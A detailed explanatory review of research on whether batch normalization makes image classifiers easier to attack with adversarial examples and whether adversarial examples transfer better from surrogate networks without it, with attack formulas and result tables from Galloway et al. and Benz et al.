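# Batch normalization and the transferability of adversarial examples

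## What are batch normalization, adversarial examples and transfer attacks?

Batch normalization (BN) is a layer that engineers add to neural networks to make training faster and more stable. It shifts and rescales the numbers passing through the network so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one before they reach the next layer. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it at Google in *Batch Normalization*. Adding the layer to an image classifier let them match the original network's accuracy in less than half the training steps, and with a higher learning rate and some other adjustments they needed 14 times fewer. The layer soon became a standard part of image classifiers, although researchers still disagree about why it helps.

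Since 2019 several groups have linked the layer to a well-known weakness of these classifiers. A change to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer. An image deliberately changed in this way is called an adversarial example, and an example made to fool one classifier will often fool others too.

### How batch normalization works

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, and each number, called an activation, shows how strongly the filter responded at that position. The network trains on small batches of images, often 32 or 128 at a time. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were.

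BN treats each channel separately. For one channel, collect the activations from every image in the batch and every position in the grid, and call them $x_1, \dots, x_m$. A batch of 32 images with a 56 by 56 grid gives 100,352 of them. The layer then computes

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu_B)^2,$$

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+c}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\hat{x}_i+\beta.$$

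Here $\mu_B$ is the mean of the values, $\sigma_B^2$ is their variance, and $\sigma_B$ is their standard deviation. The tiny constant $c$ only prevents division by zero. The normalized value is $\hat{x}_i$, and the layer's output is $y_i$.

The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are parameters that the network learns along with its other weights, one pair per channel. They are included because normalization alone could restrict what a layer can represent. If a channel is best left unnormalized, training can set $\gamma$ to the channel's standard deviation and $\beta$ to its mean, which restores the original values.

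Ioffe and Szegedy place the batch normalization layer between the filters and the nonlinearity. Multiplying all the filter weights by the same positive number then has practically no effect on the output, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. They give this as one reason why normalized networks tolerate higher learning rates.

### Batch statistics and running statistics

The mean and variance in the formula, called the batch statistics, come from the images that the network is processing together. Statistics for the whole training set would be more accurate, but the activations change whenever the weights change, so the network would have to process every image again after every update, which would take far too much computation.

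Training also cannot treat the mean as a fixed number. Ioffe and Szegedy give the example of a layer that adds a learned constant to its activations just before the mean is subtracted. If the update rule does not account for the mean's dependence on that constant, each update raises the constant to reduce the loss, but subtracting the mean cancels the increase and leaves the loss unchanged. The constant then grows without limit. Batch statistics avoid this because they are part of the computation, so the gradient accounts for them.

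At inference, when the trained network classifies new images, batch statistics become a nuisance. They make the answer for one image depend on which other images arrive with it, and a user may submit only one. The layer therefore switches to running statistics, which are averages of the batch statistics that it stored during training. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, write the update for the mean as

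$$\hat{\mu} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\hat{\mu} + \tau\,\mu_B,$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the running mean and $\tau$ sets how much weight the newest batch gets. The variance follows the same rule. Some papers call the results population statistics. Once training ends these numbers stop changing, and the layer reduces to multiplying each activation by one constant and adding another.

For example, suppose a channel has only the four values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a batch. Their mean is 5. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.24. Ignoring $c$, and with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the value 8 becomes (8 − 5) / 2.24, or about 1.34. If the layer instead uses running statistics, with a stored mean of 4 and a stored standard deviation of 2, the same 8 becomes (8 − 4) / 2 = 2. The other images in the batch can change the result even more.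 In a batch with the values 8, 10, 12 and 14, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is still about 2.24, so the 8 becomes about −1.34.

When batches are large and drawn from the same kind of images, the two sets of statistics are usually close. They can differ more when batches are small. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, trained the same 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that its error rose from 23.6% with 32 images per processor to 34.7% with two. The usual explanation is that the mean of two images is a poor estimate. Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, suggest an additional explanation, which is that a network trained with small batches can learn to pass information between distant parts of its input through the shared mean and variance, and can no longer do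 so when running statistics replace them.

### Other normalization layers

Trouble with small batches is one reason why alternatives exist. Wu and He show that the common ones all use the formula above, including a learned scale and shift for each channel, and differ only in which activations they average over:

- Instance normalization takes one image and one channel at a time and averages over the positions in the grid.
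- Layer normalization takes one image at a time and averages over all its channels and positions together.
- Group normalization splits the channels into groups, 32 by default, and averages over the positions and channels of one group within one image.

None of the three mixes information between images, so they need no running statistics and compute the same thing in training and at inference. An unnormalized network has the same architecture but no normalization layers, and most experiments on BN and adversarial examples use one as the comparison.

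### Adversarial examples and their size

An altered image $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if the network gives it a label other than $y$, the correct label for the original image $x$. The change to the pixel values, $\delta$, must stay within an agreed limit $\varepsilon$, since otherwise replacing the whole picture would count.

Researchers usually measure the size of $\delta$ in one of two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel, but each only a little. The $\ell_2$ size is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An $\ell_2$ limit lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

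Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, test networks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1/255 and an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.25, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The $\ell_\infty$ limit is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The $\ell_2$ limit is stricter for larger images. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, shifts each value by a little more than one brightness step. On a 224 by 224 colour image, it shifts each value by only about a sixth of a step.

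For this reason, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, scale their $\ell_2$ limit with image size by multiplying the $\ell_\infty$ limit by the square root of the number of pixel values. Results from different papers are comparable only if they use the same limits, pixel scale and image size.

### How the attacks work

Most attacks use the same kind of gradient computation as training. Training computes how the loss would change if the weights changed, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L(x,y)$, which describes how the loss would change if the pixels changed. It then adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

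The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry. If the gradient at three pixel values is 0.9, −0.002 and 0.04, FGSM raises the first and third by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the second by $\varepsilon$, so each value changes by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget.

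FGSM's single step is enough if the loss is almost linear within the allowed range. If the loss curves, the gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the loss farther away, and FGSM may miss adversarial examples. A network can then appear robust only because FGSM failed to find them, so Benz and colleagues use an iterative attack to measure robustness.

Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The iterative version of FGSM (I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method or BIM) repeats

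$$x^{N} = \operatorname{Clip}\big\{x^{N-1} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{N-1},y)\big)\big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the clipping keeps the image within the limits. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also moves in small steps, and after any step that leaves the allowed region it returns to the nearest point inside. PGD often starts from a random point near the image. Galloway and colleagues switch that option off, and under an $\ell_\infty$ limit the two methods then amount to much the same algorithm.

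Benz and colleagues use a typical setting for PGD, with 20 steps of $\varepsilon/8$ each. Together the steps cover two and a half times the distance from the original image to the edge of the allowed region, so the attack has room to change direction. Benz and colleagues also run PGD with a different loss, devised by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which compares the network's score for the correct class with its highest score for any wrong class.

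Three variants of I-FGSM appear often in work on transfer, and each tries to find changes that depend less on the peculiarities of one network:

- Momentum (MI-FGSM) adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one, which steadies the direction of the steps.
- Input diversity (DI-FGSM) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing some of the gradients.
- The translation-invariant attack (TI-FGSM) blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging it over many slightly shifted copies of the image.

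### Attacking one network through another

All these methods need a network's gradients. If the attacker computes them on the network under test, the attack is called white-box. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of robustness, is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a specified attack of a specified size. A stronger attack may lower this figure, so robust accuracy is best read as an upper limit on the network's robustness.

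Attackers often can't access a classifier's gradients, for instance when it runs on someone else's server. In a transfer attack, they instead train or download their own network, the surrogate, craft adversarial examples on it with an attack such as I-FGSM, and submit those images to the network they want to fool, the target. The attack works to the extent that the two networks make the same mistakes. Benz and colleagues call the surrogate a "substitute", and "source" is also common.

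Papers score transfer attacks by either the transfer success rate, which is the share of the adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, or the target's remaining accuracy. Better transfer means a higher success rate but a lower accuracy. Galloway and colleagues report accuracy. Benz and colleagues do not name their measure, but their figures reach 100 where surrogate and target are the same network, which makes sense only for a success rate.

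Converting one score into the other takes care because the target also misclassifies some ordinary images. Suppose a target correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 images before an attack and 320 after it. Its remaining accuracy is 32%, and it misclassifies 68% of the adversarial examples. But it already misclassified 200 of the images before the attack. If the attack corrected none of those, it turned 480 of the 800 correct answers into wrong ones, or 60%. This problem has little effect on comparisons of two surrogates against the same target on the same images.

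### The two claims about batch normalization

Galloway and colleagues made the first claim in 2019, that a network with BN is easier to attack directly than the same network without it, even though BN often improves accuracy on ordinary images.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon supported that claim in a 2020 paper, published at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2021. They also added the second claim, that adversarial examples crafted on a surrogate with BN fool other networks less often than those crafted on a surrogate without it. An attacker using a surrogate would therefore do better to leave BN out. Benz and colleagues attribute both effects to BN making a network rely more on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small change to the image can alter enough to mislead the network.

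## Does batch normalization make a network easier to attack directly?

Researchers test this claim with white-box attacks on pairs of networks that share an architecture and training images, one with BN and one without. In every pair that Galloway et al. and Benz et al. tested, the network with BN was less accurate under iterative attacks. The gap ranges from less than one percentage point to more than 40, and its cause is less well established.

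### Tests on photographs

Galloway and colleagues ran most of their tests on VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers. VGG was developed independently of BN, so removing BN does not disrupt the design. Newer architectures such as ResNet were designed with BN, and removing it may disrupt more than one thing at once.

They trained an eight-layer version, VGG8, on two sets of small colour images: SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles in ten classes). They also trained WideResNets, 28-layer networks with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layers after it. They used Fixup, a way of choosing the initial weights, to train a WideResNet with only one BN layer, just before the classifier. The WideResNet comparison is therefore between many BN layers and one.

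The attack was PGD with 20 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03. Galloway and colleagues had rescaled the pixel values, so that limit is about four brightness steps out of 255 on SVHN and about two on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without BN and then with it.

| Images and network | Ordinary images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6 / 94.5 | 27.1 / 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9 / 88.7 | 52.9 / 35.7 |
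| CIFAR-10, WideResNet (Fixup / BN) | 94.6 / 95.9 | 20.3 / 14.9 |

In all three pairs, BN improved accuracy on ordinary images but lowered it under attack, by about 17 points for both VGG8 networks. The drops varied more under an $\ell_2$ attack. Accuracy fell from 22.0% to 1.6% on SVHN, but only from 65.6% to 59.7% for VGG8 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4% to 8.3% for the WideResNet.

Galloway and colleagues also downloaded VGG networks that other people had trained on ImageNet, in four depths, each with and without BN. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. Under an attack of less than one brightness step, the versions with BN scored 8.5 to 11 points lower. When only the first guess counted, the gap was 2.4 to 4.2 points. But the architecture can matter more than BN. A DenseNet with BN had 34.8% accuracy under the same attack, higher than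 three of the four VGG networks without BN.

Benz and colleagues tested nine pairs on the same three image collections. These are their PGD results for three of the pairs, again without BN first:

| Images and network | Ordinary images | $\ell_2$ limit 0.25 | $\ell_\infty$ limit 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 71.59 / 73.37 | 15.55 / 6.04 | 1.79 / 0.55 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 71.60 / 76.54 | 28.00 / 19.50 | 2.17 / 0.53 |
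| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 92.15 / 95.6 | 29.24 / 9.15 | 49.33 / 36.37 |

Benz and colleagues ran four attacks on each pair, using PGD and the Carlini-Wagner variant under both limits, and the network with BN did worse in all 36 comparisons. Some of these comparisons are not independent of the earlier work, because Benz and colleagues trained the ResNets themselves but took their ImageNet VGG networks from the same public library that Galloway and colleagues had used.

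On ImageNet, a change of one brightness step fools the ResNet50s with and without BN on almost every image. BN makes the network more fragile there, but removing it doesn't make the network robust.

### A perceptron with one normalized layer

In all the pairs above, the network with BN was also more accurate on ordinary images. More accurate networks are often less robust, so part of the gap might come from the extra accuracy rather than from any other effect of BN. One experiment by Galloway and colleagues largely avoids this problem.

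They trained two versions of a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. The network had two hidden layers, and in one version, one of them used BN. The two versions did about equally well on ordinary test digits, classifying 97.95% and 97.88% correctly.

The attack was I-FGSM with 100 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of the pixel values. Accuracy fell to 66.7% without BN and to 22.9% with it. On the 10,000 test digits, the attack turned about 3,100 correct answers into errors without BN and about 7,500 with it.

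This is the clearest evidence for the claim, because the two networks differ in only one layer and have almost the same ordinary accuracy. But it comes from the easiest task and the smallest network, and the attack was not especially strong. Its 100 steps of 0.001 add up to exactly the limit on the perturbation, so it could reach that limit only by never changing direction. A stronger attack would probably lower both figures.

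### Weight decay and image size

Galloway and colleagues then enlarged the digits to 56 and 84 pixels wide, and the perceptron became easier to attack with or without BN. Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had predicted this in 2018, arguing that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of input values. A single linear unit shows the reasoning. It computes a score $s = w\cdot x + b$ from $d$ pixel values. An attacker who may change each value by $\varepsilon$ moves every one in the harmful direction, so the score changes by

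$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| \;\approx\; \varepsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt{d},$$

because the usual random initialization gives each weight a size of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$. An image twice as wide has four times as many pixels, so the damage doubles.

That calculation describes a network before training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same pattern after training, but their networks contained BN, and Galloway and colleagues suspected that BN had preserved it. They tried weight decay instead, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. A linear classifier's score equals the length of $w$ times the image's distance from the boundary between the classes. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the boundary away from the images or by lengthening $w$. Only the first makes the images harder to attack, and weight decay discourages the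 second.

They first tested a classifier with a single linear layer. Without weight decay, its accuracy under FGSM was 53.9% at the original image size, a third of that at 56 pixels and about a tenth of that at 84. When they increased weight decay with image size, the classifier kept at least 96% of its original accuracy under FGSM up to 112 pixels, and its accuracy on ordinary images dropped by little more than 1%.

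They then used the same penalties on the perceptron. The table shows accuracy in percent under the 100-step attack.

| Image width | Weight decay | Without BN | With BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | no | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| 56 | no | 53.2 | 8.6 |
| 84 | no | 47.6 | 6.1 |
| 56 | yes | 87.9 | 66.2 |
| 84 | yes | 87.9 | 65.1 |

So larger images do not have to make a network more vulnerable. Galloway and colleagues attribute this to replacing BN with weight decay, but their own figures suggest that weight decay accounts for most of the effect. When weight decay is used, even the perceptron with BN loses only about one point of accuracy under attack between 56 and 84 pixels. It still scores more than 20 points below the perceptron without BN at either size. Part of that gap comes from lower accuracy overall. On ordinary digits at 84 pixels, the perceptron trained with weight decay scored 93.3% with BN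 and 97.0% without it.

An enlarged digit contains no detail that the small one lacked, so the experiment says little about photographs whose extra pixels carry new information.

### A one-step attack gives the opposite result

Networks with BN look more robust under FGSM. Benz and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with a single step of 4/255. VGG16 kept 23.26% accuracy without BN and 51.28% with it. Accuracy was also higher with BN for VGG11 (32.51% without, 40.86% with) and ResNet50 (28.23% without, 38.07% with).

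Benz and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. They found that the gradient of a network with BN changes direction more over short distances, so the single gradient that FGSM computes is a worse guide.

Suppose two networks each give a wrong answer once the loss on an image passes 1, and the loss starts at 0.2 in both. In the first, it rises steadily by 0.25 for each brightness step and reaches 1.2 after four. In the second, it rises to 1.2 after one brightness step, then falls to 0.6 by the fourth. FGSM with a limit of four moves all four steps at once, so it fools the first network but not the second. An iterative attack finds the peak and fools the second network too, even with a limit of one. The second network is easier to attack, but it looks safer when tested with FGSM.

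The ResNet50 figures confirm that FGSM misses adversarial examples in this way. On the CIFAR-10 version with BN, FGSM with a limit of 4/255 left 38.07% accuracy, but PGD with a limit of only 1/255 left 36.37%. Every image within PGD's limit was also within FGSM's, so FGSM missed some adversarial examples that PGD found.

Researchers call this kind of false robustness gradient masking. A comparison that used only FGSM would conclude that BN protects a network.

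### Lost information and exploding gradients

Galloway and colleagues explain the vulnerability in two parts. The first is that BN discards information. At the start of training, it gives every channel the same mean and variance. Differences in mean and variance help the last layer separate the classes and tell a clear example from an ambiguous one. The learned scale and shift cannot restore these differences, because they are the same for every batch, while the mean and variance that BN removes vary between batches.

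When BN uses batch statistics, swapping one image in a batch changes the representation of every other image, and Galloway and colleagues argue that each additional BN layer enlarges the change. To illustrate this, they passed points from two concentric circles through an untrained linear network. The circles were mixed together by the 14th layer with BN but stayed apart without it, regardless of the number of layers.

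In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) calculated how signals behave on average in very wide networks with random weights. They proved that BN makes gradients in these networks grow exponentially with the number of layers, and that no choice of initial weight variance or activation function prevents this. If the gradient that reaches the image is large, an attacker can change the loss a great deal with a small change to the pixels.

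However, exponential growth requires depth. If each layer multiplied the gradient by 1.2, fifty layers would multiply it by about 9,100, but two layers by only 1.44. The perceptron had a single BN layer and still lost 44 points. Galloway and colleagues themselves write that one BN layer is enough to cause severe vulnerability, and that BN tends to smooth the loss in fairly shallow networks.

The damage from BN didn't grow with network depth either, though it should have if exploding gradients were the main cause. In a longer training run on CIFAR-10, BN lowered accuracy under attack by 15 points in VGG8, 10 in VGG11 and 12 in VGG13. On SVHN, the 19-layer VGG with BN kept 24.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for the eight-layer one.

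The theory is also difficult to apply to a trained network. Yang and colleagues found that a single step of training greatly reduced the spread in the size of the gradients. In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues (2023) constructed a linear network with BN whose gradients provably stay bounded at any depth, so the explosion isn't inevitable. The argument that images in a batch affect one another applies only to batch statistics, which a trained network normally doesn't use. It may describe how BN shapes the features a network learns, but it cannot describe what happens during the attack.

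Galloway and colleagues estimated how much information perceptrons with BN keep about their input beyond what they need for the label. The networks that kept the least were among the easiest to attack, though the researchers had expected them to be more robust. They suggest that BN may discard too much information, and leave the question to later work. Their finding on batch size is also hard to reconcile with the account. In networks of up to about 25 layers with BN, robustness fell as batches grew, even though swapping one image changes the mean of a large batch less than that of a small one.

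In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove that the Lipschitz constant of a network with BN, the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs, can grow exponentially with depth, even if no layer's weights stretch anything. BN divides each channel by how much that channel varies, so it magnifies a channel that barely varies. If an attacker adds a tiny variation where there was none, each successive layer can enlarge it. Soleymani and colleagues use this effect to construct a classifier that is confident about an input but changes its answer after an exponentially small change to that input.

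The proof covers the worst case, using weights chosen to produce it. When Soleymani and colleagues passed ordinary pairs of nearby inputs through the same network, the distance between them hardly grew with depth. Their network also normalizes with batch statistics, and the input the attacker changes is a whole batch.

A simpler mechanism would work at any depth. A BN layer with running statistics multiplies each channel by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$. If the stored standard deviation is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 1, the layer multiplies the channel by about 10, including whatever an attacker has added to it. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) therefore limits how far a convolution and the BN layer after it can together stretch an input, since the BN layer could undo a limit on the convolution alone. An unnormalized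 network could reach the same magnification with larger weights, but weight decay would discourage that. Weight decay does much less to limit magnification when a BN layer follows the weights, because BN cancels their scale. Galloway and colleagues did not measure these scaling factors in their perceptron, so this is only a possible explanation. Awais and colleagues also blame the running statistics, but their explanation is that attacked images no longer match them.

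### Other differences between the paired networks

BN changes how a network trains, so two otherwise identical networks, one with BN and one without, may differ in other ways after training. For example, BN allows a higher learning rate, but the first comparisons on SVHN and CIFAR-10 used 0.01 for both VGG8 networks, which might have held back the one with BN. Galloway and colleagues therefore trained VGG networks for up to 350 epochs (passes through the training images) and started those with BN at a learning rate of 0.1. Even so, VGG8 kept 40.6% accuracy under attack with BN, compared with 55.6% without it.

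Ordinary accuracy is harder to rule out as an explanation. The same experiment allows a rough check, because some networks of different depths were about equally accurate. An 11-layer VGG without BN scored 90.4% on ordinary images and 53.7% under attack, while an eight-layer VGG with BN scored 90.5% and 40.6%, which suggests that BN is harmful. But a 13-layer VGG without BN scored 91.7% and 40.3%, and an 11-layer one with BN scored 91.2% and 43.8%, so the network with BN did slightly better under attack in that pair. Neither comparison isolates the effect of BN, because depth also differs. They do suggest that the large gaps between networks of the same depth partly reflect the higher ordinary accuracy of those with BN. The perceptron result remains the best answer to this objection.

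Using the same weight decay doesn't necessarily constrain the two networks equally either, because BN cancels the scale of the weights before it. In the perceptron on 56-pixel digits, adding weight decay to both versions reduced the gap from about 45 points to 22.

The large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Galloway and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three to five random seeds, and the standard errors were mostly below one point. The ImageNet networks were each trained only once, and Benz and colleagues give no spread for any of their figures, so the smaller differences there are less reliable. The agreement among all their pairs is stronger evidence than the result for any single pair.

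Galloway and colleagues say they did not intend a formal security evaluation, but they did check that a stronger attack left their result intact. On SVHN, moving from I-FGSM to PGD with larger steps lowered the accuracy of both VGG8 networks by about four or five points, and the gap between them stayed at 17 points. Doubling the number of PGD steps on a 16-layer VGG changed its accuracy by less than half a point.

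One of Benz and colleagues' results depends more on which loss the attack uses. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_2$ limit, PGD with the ordinary loss left 29.24% accuracy without BN and 9.15% with it. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the figures were 17.09% and 8.72%. The stronger attack cut the gap from 20 points to about eight, almost entirely by finding more adversarial examples for the network without BN. The ordinary loss had made that network look more robust than it was, whereas FGSM, a weak attack, did the same for the network with BN.

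The current standard is AutoAttack, which *EasyRobust* (2025) describes as a combination of four attacks. Three use gradients and one only queries the network's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Neither Galloway and colleagues nor Benz and colleagues used AutoAttack, and using it could widen or narrow the gaps.

### Later tests

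Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, come closest to repeating the comparison with a newer attack. They attacked an ordinary ResNet50 and a version designed to work without normalization, both trained on ImageNet in the usual way. One of their attacks was APGD-CE, a part of AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. With a limit of 8/255, both networks kept almost no accuracy. An attack that large can't reveal a difference between two networks that fail at 1/255, so the result does not contradict the earlier ones. It does show that, for networks trained on ordinary images, BN matters only within a narrow range of attack sizes.

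Several groups have since started from this claim and studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, took a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and retrained only its BN layers on adversarial examples. This alone gave the network some robustness, so the layers' scale and shift can also be set to make a network more robust. *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (Zeise and Vlaar, 2025) also varies how the BN layers learn during adversarial training. In a post about that work, Vlaar (2025) notes that these layers typically hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters. Neither study retests pairs of normally trained networks.

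Newer experiments by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues provide some support for the view that BN makes networks easier to attack. The experiments mainly compared ways of limiting how far a layer can stretch its input, but removing BN made the networks more robust to 50-step PGD and to the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which includes this work, reports the same benefit but adds that removing BN noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary images and made training harder. One architecture could not be trained at all without BN.

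## Do adversarial examples transfer better from networks without batch normalization?

Adversarial examples transferred better from surrogates without batch normalization (BN) in almost every comparison in the two papers that test this directly. Galloway and colleagues ran a small test in a 2019 appendix, and Benz and colleagues ran a larger one in 2020. The gain from removing BN ranged from less than one percentage point to 38. All the targets were convolutional networks, and all the attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer from the target counted as a success.

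### VGG surrogates and VGG targets

Galloway and colleagues took two 11-layer VGG networks, one with BN and one without, from the same library as their other ImageNet networks. They attacked each with I-FGSM on 2,048 validation images, then tested the altered images on VGG networks with 13, 16 and 19 layers. The attack took ten steps of 0.005 on rescaled pixel values, so it could change each value by at most about three brightness levels out of 255. That limit is several times the one in their white-box tests on ImageNet. They chose larger steps to improve transfer.

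The table gives the target's accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means better transfer.

| Target | Surrogate without BN | Surrogate with BN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 without BN | 37.8 | 58.2 | 20.4 |
| VGG16 without BN | 43.8 | 61.6 | 17.8 |
| VGG19 without BN | 47.9 | 64.4 | 16.5 |
| VGG13 with BN | 42.9 | 45.0 | 2.1 |
| VGG16 with BN | 49.6 | 54.1 | 4.5 |
| VGG19 with BN | 53.8 | 58.7 | 4.9 |

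The surrogate without BN did better against all six targets. The VGG19 without BN is about 72% accurate on ordinary images, so examples from the surrogate with BN lowered its accuracy by about 8 points, and examples from the surrogate without BN lowered it by about 24. When a correct label anywhere in its top five guesses counts, this network's accuracy was 90.9% on ordinary images, 90.4% on examples from the surrogate with BN, and 81.6% on examples from the surrogate without BN.

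The attack reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the surrogate with BN and to 1.2% on the one without. The surrogate with BN was slightly easier to fool directly, so a failed attack on it does not explain why its adversarial examples were less effective against other networks.

Similarity between networks may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because examples from the unnormalized surrogate transferred slightly better even to the targets with BN. Two networks with BN may process images in much the same way, and so may two networks without it. If only this similarity mattered, examples from the surrogate with BN should have transferred better to the targets with BN.

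Matching does seem to matter, however. Suppose that leaving BN out of the surrogate is worth $a$ points against any target, and that having the same normalization as the target is worth $m$ points. Against a target without BN, the unnormalized surrogate has both advantages. Against a target with BN, it has only $a$, and the other surrogate has $m$. The differences in the table are then

$$d_{\text{target without BN}} = a + m, \qquad d_{\text{target with BN}} = a - m.$$

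For VGG13, these are 20.4 and 2.1, so $a$ is about 11 and $m$ is about 9. The same calculation gives about 11 and 7 for VGG16, and about 11 and 6 for VGG19. If matching were the only effect, $a$ would be zero. The calculation assumes that the two effects add up, which may not be exactly true.

The differences for the targets with BN are small enough to warrant some caution. The 2.1-point difference for VGG13 amounts to about 43 of the 2,048 images. The other two differences are larger and in the same direction, but all three come from the same two surrogates and the same images, so they are not independent confirmations.

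### What the VGG test says about gradient masking

Galloway and colleagues ran this test to check their white-box results. On ImageNet, BN had made VGG16 and VGG19 more robust to random noise but more vulnerable to PGD. This raised the possibility that gradient masking had made the networks without BN look robust. Transferred examples can help test for this because the attacker does not need the target's gradients.

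The argument compares transfer in opposite directions. Targets without BN, attacked from the surrogate with BN, were 10.5 to 16.4 points more accurate than targets with BN attacked from the surrogate without it. But this comparison changes the surrogate and the target at the same time. When the surrogate is held fixed, the effect of BN on the target depends on which surrogate is used. Examples from the surrogate with BN left VGG13 with 58.2% accuracy without BN and 45.0% with it, so BN seems to make the target more vulnerable. Examples from the surrogate without BN left it with 37.8% accuracy without BN and 42.9% with it, so there BN seems to have the opposite effect.

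The same figures provide a better argument against the idea that the absence of BN masks gradients. The unnormalized VGG11 was the better surrogate against every target, and an attack needs informative gradients to produce examples that transfer well.

### Four pairs of surrogates and four attacks

Benz and colleagues compared surrogates with and without batch normalization, using VGG19 and ResNet50 on ImageNet and VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each surrogate with I-FGSM and its momentum (MI), input-diversity (DI) and translation-invariant (TI) variants, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on six networks per dataset. The ImageNet targets were ResNet50, ResNet152, DenseNet121, VGG19, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2. The CIFAR-10 targets were AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, a DenseNet, a WideResNet and a ResNeXt.

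The paper's printed averages cover all six targets, including any that shares the surrogate's architecture. When the surrogate has BN, the success rate on that target is always 100%, which suggests that surrogate and target are the same network. That would make it a white-box attack, not a test of transfer, so the averages below leave that target out. They are calculated from the individual success rates in the paper and its supplement, and match the printed averages only in the ResNet18 row, where no target shares the surrogate's architecture. Each cell gives the transfer success rate in percent, first without BN in the surrogate and then with it.

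| Images and surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | DI-FGSM | TI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 57.8 / 41.6 | 68.0 / 55.4 | 66.3 / 56.8 | 63.2 / 52.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 88.7 / 69.1 | 90.9 / 79.4 | 96.4 / 89.4 | 90.1 / 72.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 87.0 / 72.8 | 87.4 / 80.9 | 88.0 / 78.4 | 88.9 / 69.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 89.6 / 71.4 | 89.3 / 79.6 | 89.6 / 77.5 | 90.9 / 67.8 |

Removing BN raised the average in all 16 cases, by 6.5 to 23 points. The printed averages understate the gain because they include the shared architecture. For ResNet50 under I-FGSM, they are 90.3% without BN and 74.2% with it, a gap of 16 points. Excluding the shared architecture widens the gap to almost 20 points.

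One average in the preprint is also wrong. It is given as 57.8% for the ResNet18 with BN under TI-FGSM, but the six success rates beside it average 67.8%. Benz and colleagues' supplement to the conference paper has the correct figure. Using the preprint's figure would make the gap 33 points instead of 23.

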